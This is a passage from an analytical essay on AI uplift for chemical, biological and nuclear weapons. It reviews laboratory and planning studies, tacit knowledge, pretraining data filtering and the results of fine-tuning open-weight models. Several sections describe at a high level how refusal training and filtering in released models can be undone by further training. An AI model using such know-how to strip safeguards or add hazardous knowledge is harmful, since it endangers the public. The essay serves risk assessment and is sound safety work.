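Hands-on studies with other tasks are rare and small. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a standard procedure. The study defines real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skills until they can do a complex task competently, which is much harder than answering questions about it. It identifies a lack of skill, more often than a lack of knowledge, as the main obstacle.

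The largest recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), measured planning. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

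The model met this standard in only one of the four fields. Yet in every field, the experts judged that at least 19% of the plans written with AI contained instruction at the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, so expert-level instruction did not reliably produce better plans overall. The standard was strict, however, because a model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would have failed it. Gupta and colleagues report that after Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds in any field. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions of what would have happened.

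All these studies tested people who used models, not people who trained them. They are still relevant to the second and third premises, because someone who cannot spot a wrong answer in a conversation cannot reliably remove it from a training set. An error could have worse consequences in training, where it can affect every later answer instead of one. But the studies did not directly test whether a novice could add knowledge to a model. Their participants were also volunteers with fixed hours, whereas a determined person might persist for years.

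### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Even a well-trained model might not be enough if important parts of the work never appear in text. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. The best-known study of its role in weapons programmes is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They argue that if every experienced designer died without training a successor, nuclear weapons would, in a limited sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention, even with the textbooks at hand.

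The evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing design. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb in 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original.

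These cases do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes a cleaner comparison. In 1952, the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, whose staff had access to everything the first one had written down. Their first two tests failed, but they had chosen unfamiliar designs, so inexperience was not the only possible reason.

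According to Nautilus, the same US laboratory later tested whether public information was enough to design a nuclear weapon. It recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about such weapons, and they produced a design from unclassified sources. This is strong evidence that secrecy alone does not protect a design, but all three had doctorates in physics, and turning a design on paper into a weapon takes much more work.

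Biology may depend even more on practical skill. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them. In her account, states found biological weapons slow and expensive to develop and rarely got the results they wanted. She considers lack of specialised knowledge the greatest barrier, but also stresses management and organisation, because knowledge spread across a team is of little use if its members don't work together.

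Few of these scholars claim that the need for tacit knowledge is an absolute barrier. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. He also notes that a laboratory may depend on the one technician who can make a new technique work, but that manufacturers later build much of that skill into a machine anyone can buy. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded the barrier in biology too.

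The sharpest criticism comes from Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They object to using "tacit knowledge" as one term for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a supervised beginner learns basic manual techniques in days and learns to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years of practice, usually with a mentor. They also argue that causing harm does not always require expert judgment, and that security policy should not rely on inexperience as a safeguard.

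The Active Site trial partly supports the view of Jia and colleagues that judgment is scarcer than manual skill. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded at one task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on practical skill. But very few people in either group finished the whole workflow, and the trial left out much of what a real project requires, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If Jia and colleagues are right, their view weakens the claim that novices could never do the physical work, but it supports the second premise, because a person needs judgment to tell a promising result from a misleading one.

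### Can a model be the trusted adviser?

The third premise assumes that the person has no adviser, but a capable model might serve as one. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in ordinary research. For each of 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, AI agents received the evidence that the scientists had at the time and were asked what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

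When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A novice could not have supplied that hint, because it takes experience to know which detail matters. The scoring criteria reflected what each laboratory had decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would have lost points. Even so, the result is similar to earlier findings that leading models are poor judges of research proposals. As of September 2026, a model could more easily replace a textbook than an experienced colleague.

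### Where the argument does not apply

This argument is about adding knowledge to a model, so it is no reassurance about dangerous knowledge the model already has. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes for a novice to miss, and a novice who can trust nearly every answer has little need to check them. But such a model already has the knowledge, so the novice only needs to elicit it, and their ignorance is much less of an obstacle.

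The first premise also allows for outside sources. Published literature contains knowledge that a model may lack, and other people have already checked much of it. A stronger model can also be a source, and a weaker model can learn from its answers even if the person training it does not understand them. Neither source is complete or always right. Papers leave out tacit knowledge, and the models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its style far better than its facts. But a person with access to either is not limited to what their own model can produce.

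One result from the computer-based study suggests how much a good source can matter. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave the participants the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored 58%, while those with it scored 53%. This was the only one of the eight sets of tests on which AI did not help. The researchers suspect that the paper already provided most of what the models would have contributed. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and models refused some requests.

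The second premise is weakest where automatic feedback can replace the missing judgment. Software is the clearest case, because someone who cannot read code can often see whether a program does what they wanted. Such feedback can also guide training, as in RLVR, although tests can miss bugs. A lack of expertise therefore protects much less against harmful software than against hazards that depend on slow and expensive experiments.

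## What have safety tests of open-weight models shown?

Several teams have tested how hard it is to give a model hazardous knowledge that it lacks. They usually trained the model on real scientific text. A novice who had to rely on the model's own output would have a far worse source, so if training on real text fails, the novice would probably fail too. But if the model learns quickly from real text, that shows little about the novice's chances, because the text supplied what the model was missing.

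### Removing the knowledge before training

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests. Once it releases the model's parameters, it can no longer block requests to downloaded copies or take those copies back. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, because later training can undo it. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford tried instead to keep models from learning dangerous material.

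The researchers removed text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded more than 8% of all documents. They tested the models' knowledge with a proxy benchmark, whose questions cover biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the harder version of the proxy benchmark, they did no better than chance. The team then trained them on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still scored poorly on the benchmark, and they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards the team had added after pretraining.

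The difference between elicitation and acquisition probably explains this. Safeguards added after pretraining mostly hide knowledge, and in the team's tests that knowledge soon returned even when the models were trained further on material unrelated to biology. The same training did not improve the filtered models' scores, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to elicit.

The filtered models lacked particular facts but could still read a scientific text and apply it. They did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer.

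### What this implies for generated data

O'Brien and colleagues did not test training a model on its own output. By the data-processing inequality, a filtered model's output cannot contain more information about the removed subject than its filtered training data. If a model was still weak on that subject after training on 300 million tokens of real text, the same amount of its own text should help even less. This argument is weaker for conclusions that follow from the biology that remained in the training data.

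To reduce its models' knowledge of the subject further, the team trained them on texts about it that Claude had rewritten with false information. The researchers expected this to lower scores on the proxy benchmark, but it often raised them. They suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with the subject's concepts, which helped them guess on a multiple-choice test. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting. A higher score after training on generated text, including a model's own, is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned any facts, because it may have picked up little more than terminology.

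The original benchmark rewarded guessing in other ways too. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for choosing at random. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The models were also weak by current standards, since the team pretrained them only until they could answer about half of the original benchmark's questions. A leading open-weight model knows far more general science, so gaps in its knowledge might be easier to fill. The benchmark tests factual knowledge, which is only part of what a real project requires.

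### How long does the ignorance last?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone who can train a model for a hundred steps can probably run a few thousand more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 on the proxy material and its test questions, and genuinely hazardous material might take more expertise to assemble. But O'Brien and colleagues say there is little understanding of how the effort spent on such data relates to what a model learns from it.

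A filter can also leave a lot of knowledge in a model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. This reduced the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. If guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%. Such a model would be less useful to a novice, but elicitation could still bring out the knowledge that remained.

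Early claims about *Deep Ignorance* were stronger than later evidence supports. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering selectively weakened specialised biological models, but that a modest amount of further training restored the lost performance when the withheld data was available. AISI, whose researchers worked on both studies, now describes filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

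The new study tested protein models rather than chatbots, and it measured how well they made predictions about proteins, not whether they could help anyone cause harm. Still, Maiwald and colleagues also treat the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as the training needed to recover the lost performance. On that reading, filtering delays someone who has the right data but does not stop them. The result also supports the premise that new knowledge needs a source, since the protein models depended largely on data from the withheld area and did not readily make up for its absence with data from elsewhere.

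In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether developers can lengthen the delay. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and filtered most medical text out of the pretraining data. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

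| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression gave more protection as the models grew, while the protection from filtering alone stayed about the same. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen to twenty novels, or a ten-thousandth of the largest model's pretraining data. These figures probably understate the protection, because a model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical articles before it learns much medicine. On medical questions, the largest suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after about eight times as much further training. It is not yet known whether the trend continues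 in models hundreds of times larger.

### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers estimated how dangerous skilled people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the most capable version they could produce did worse overall on OpenAI's biology tests than o3, one of the company's closed models. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, and fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

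OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. If anything, their comparison overstated the added risk, because they had not tried to draw out the other models' full capabilities.

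Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which they consider helpful for estimating an upper limit on the risk from novices. But that limit applies to one model and the methods of mid-2025, and the risk could be higher with a stronger model or better training.

### Official assessments in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, notes that several major developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers took this precaution without necessarily having shown that the models could provide such help. Models matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but evidence about their effect on real work was mixed.

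Realistic tests could break the law or spread dangerous information, so researchers often use harmless substitutes. According to the report, it is unclear whether these tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. The report also warns that many safeguards have not been thoroughly tested and that people can remove them from open-weight models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI reported less progress in defending open-weight models than closed ones. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) states that developers, in their model reports, and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

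Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year in November 2025. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI did not measure the lag in biology.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar gap in overall ability. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct or test versions of the model that had been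 trained further, so the biology results show how willing GLM-5.2 is to answer, but not how much hazardous biology it knows or could learn.

### What a risk assessor can infer

Model collapse and the information ceiling justify a lower estimate of one particular risk, that a novice will add missing hazardous knowledge to a model by training it on its own output. The lower estimate applies only if the novice has no better source of that knowledge and no reliable way to check the model's answers.

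It is also hard to verify that a model lacks the knowledge. Suppose it gives no correct answer in 100 attempts at a question. Its success rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts with probability $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$. At that rate, an expert who could recognise a correct answer would have an 86% chance of finding one in 64 attempts, while a novice who had to choose one of the 64 at random would be right only 3% of the time. An assessor therefore needs to consider the user's ability to check answers as well as the model's score.

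Even a justified reduction may change the total very little. Suppose an assessor estimates that a novice has a 10% chance of getting dangerous help from knowledge already in a model, a 10% chance of getting it from outside sources and a 2% chance of getting it through self-training. If these chances are independent, the total is about 21%. Ruling out self-training completely would reduce it to 19%. (The figures are invented, but the order of importance seems realistic.)

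Model collapse and performance ceilings are not a safeguard, because they limit only training on self-generated data and people can use other methods. A novice can learn more, find a knowledgeable partner or switch to another model. Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model if circumstances change, so an estimate that the risk is low has to remain valid for as long as copies exist.

Tests by expert staff may overstate what a novice could do. Specialists can choose good data, notice when training goes wrong and recognise a mistaken answer, whereas many of the novices in the laboratory trial went ahead with plans that could not have worked. But none of the studies described here asked novices to train a model, so nobody knows how large the difference is. An assessor who divides the estimate by ten to account for a novice's lack of expertise is guessing at the size of the reduction.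 The reduction would also be wrong if someone more skilled trained the model and shared it.

People with scientific training need a separate estimate. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The technical barrier may also be falling for everyone. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) warns that more capable coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools. The agents could do some of the technical work that now requires an expert, though they could not necessarily check whether the biology was right.

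Each stronger generator can also raise the ceiling for every model that learns from its output. Filtering one model's training data also helps less if people can download an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data. An assessment therefore has to consider the other models available at the time, and it can quickly go out of date. In December 2025, people could use a model as capable overall as GPT-5.2 only through OpenAI's servers and safeguards. Six months later, they could download one about as capable.
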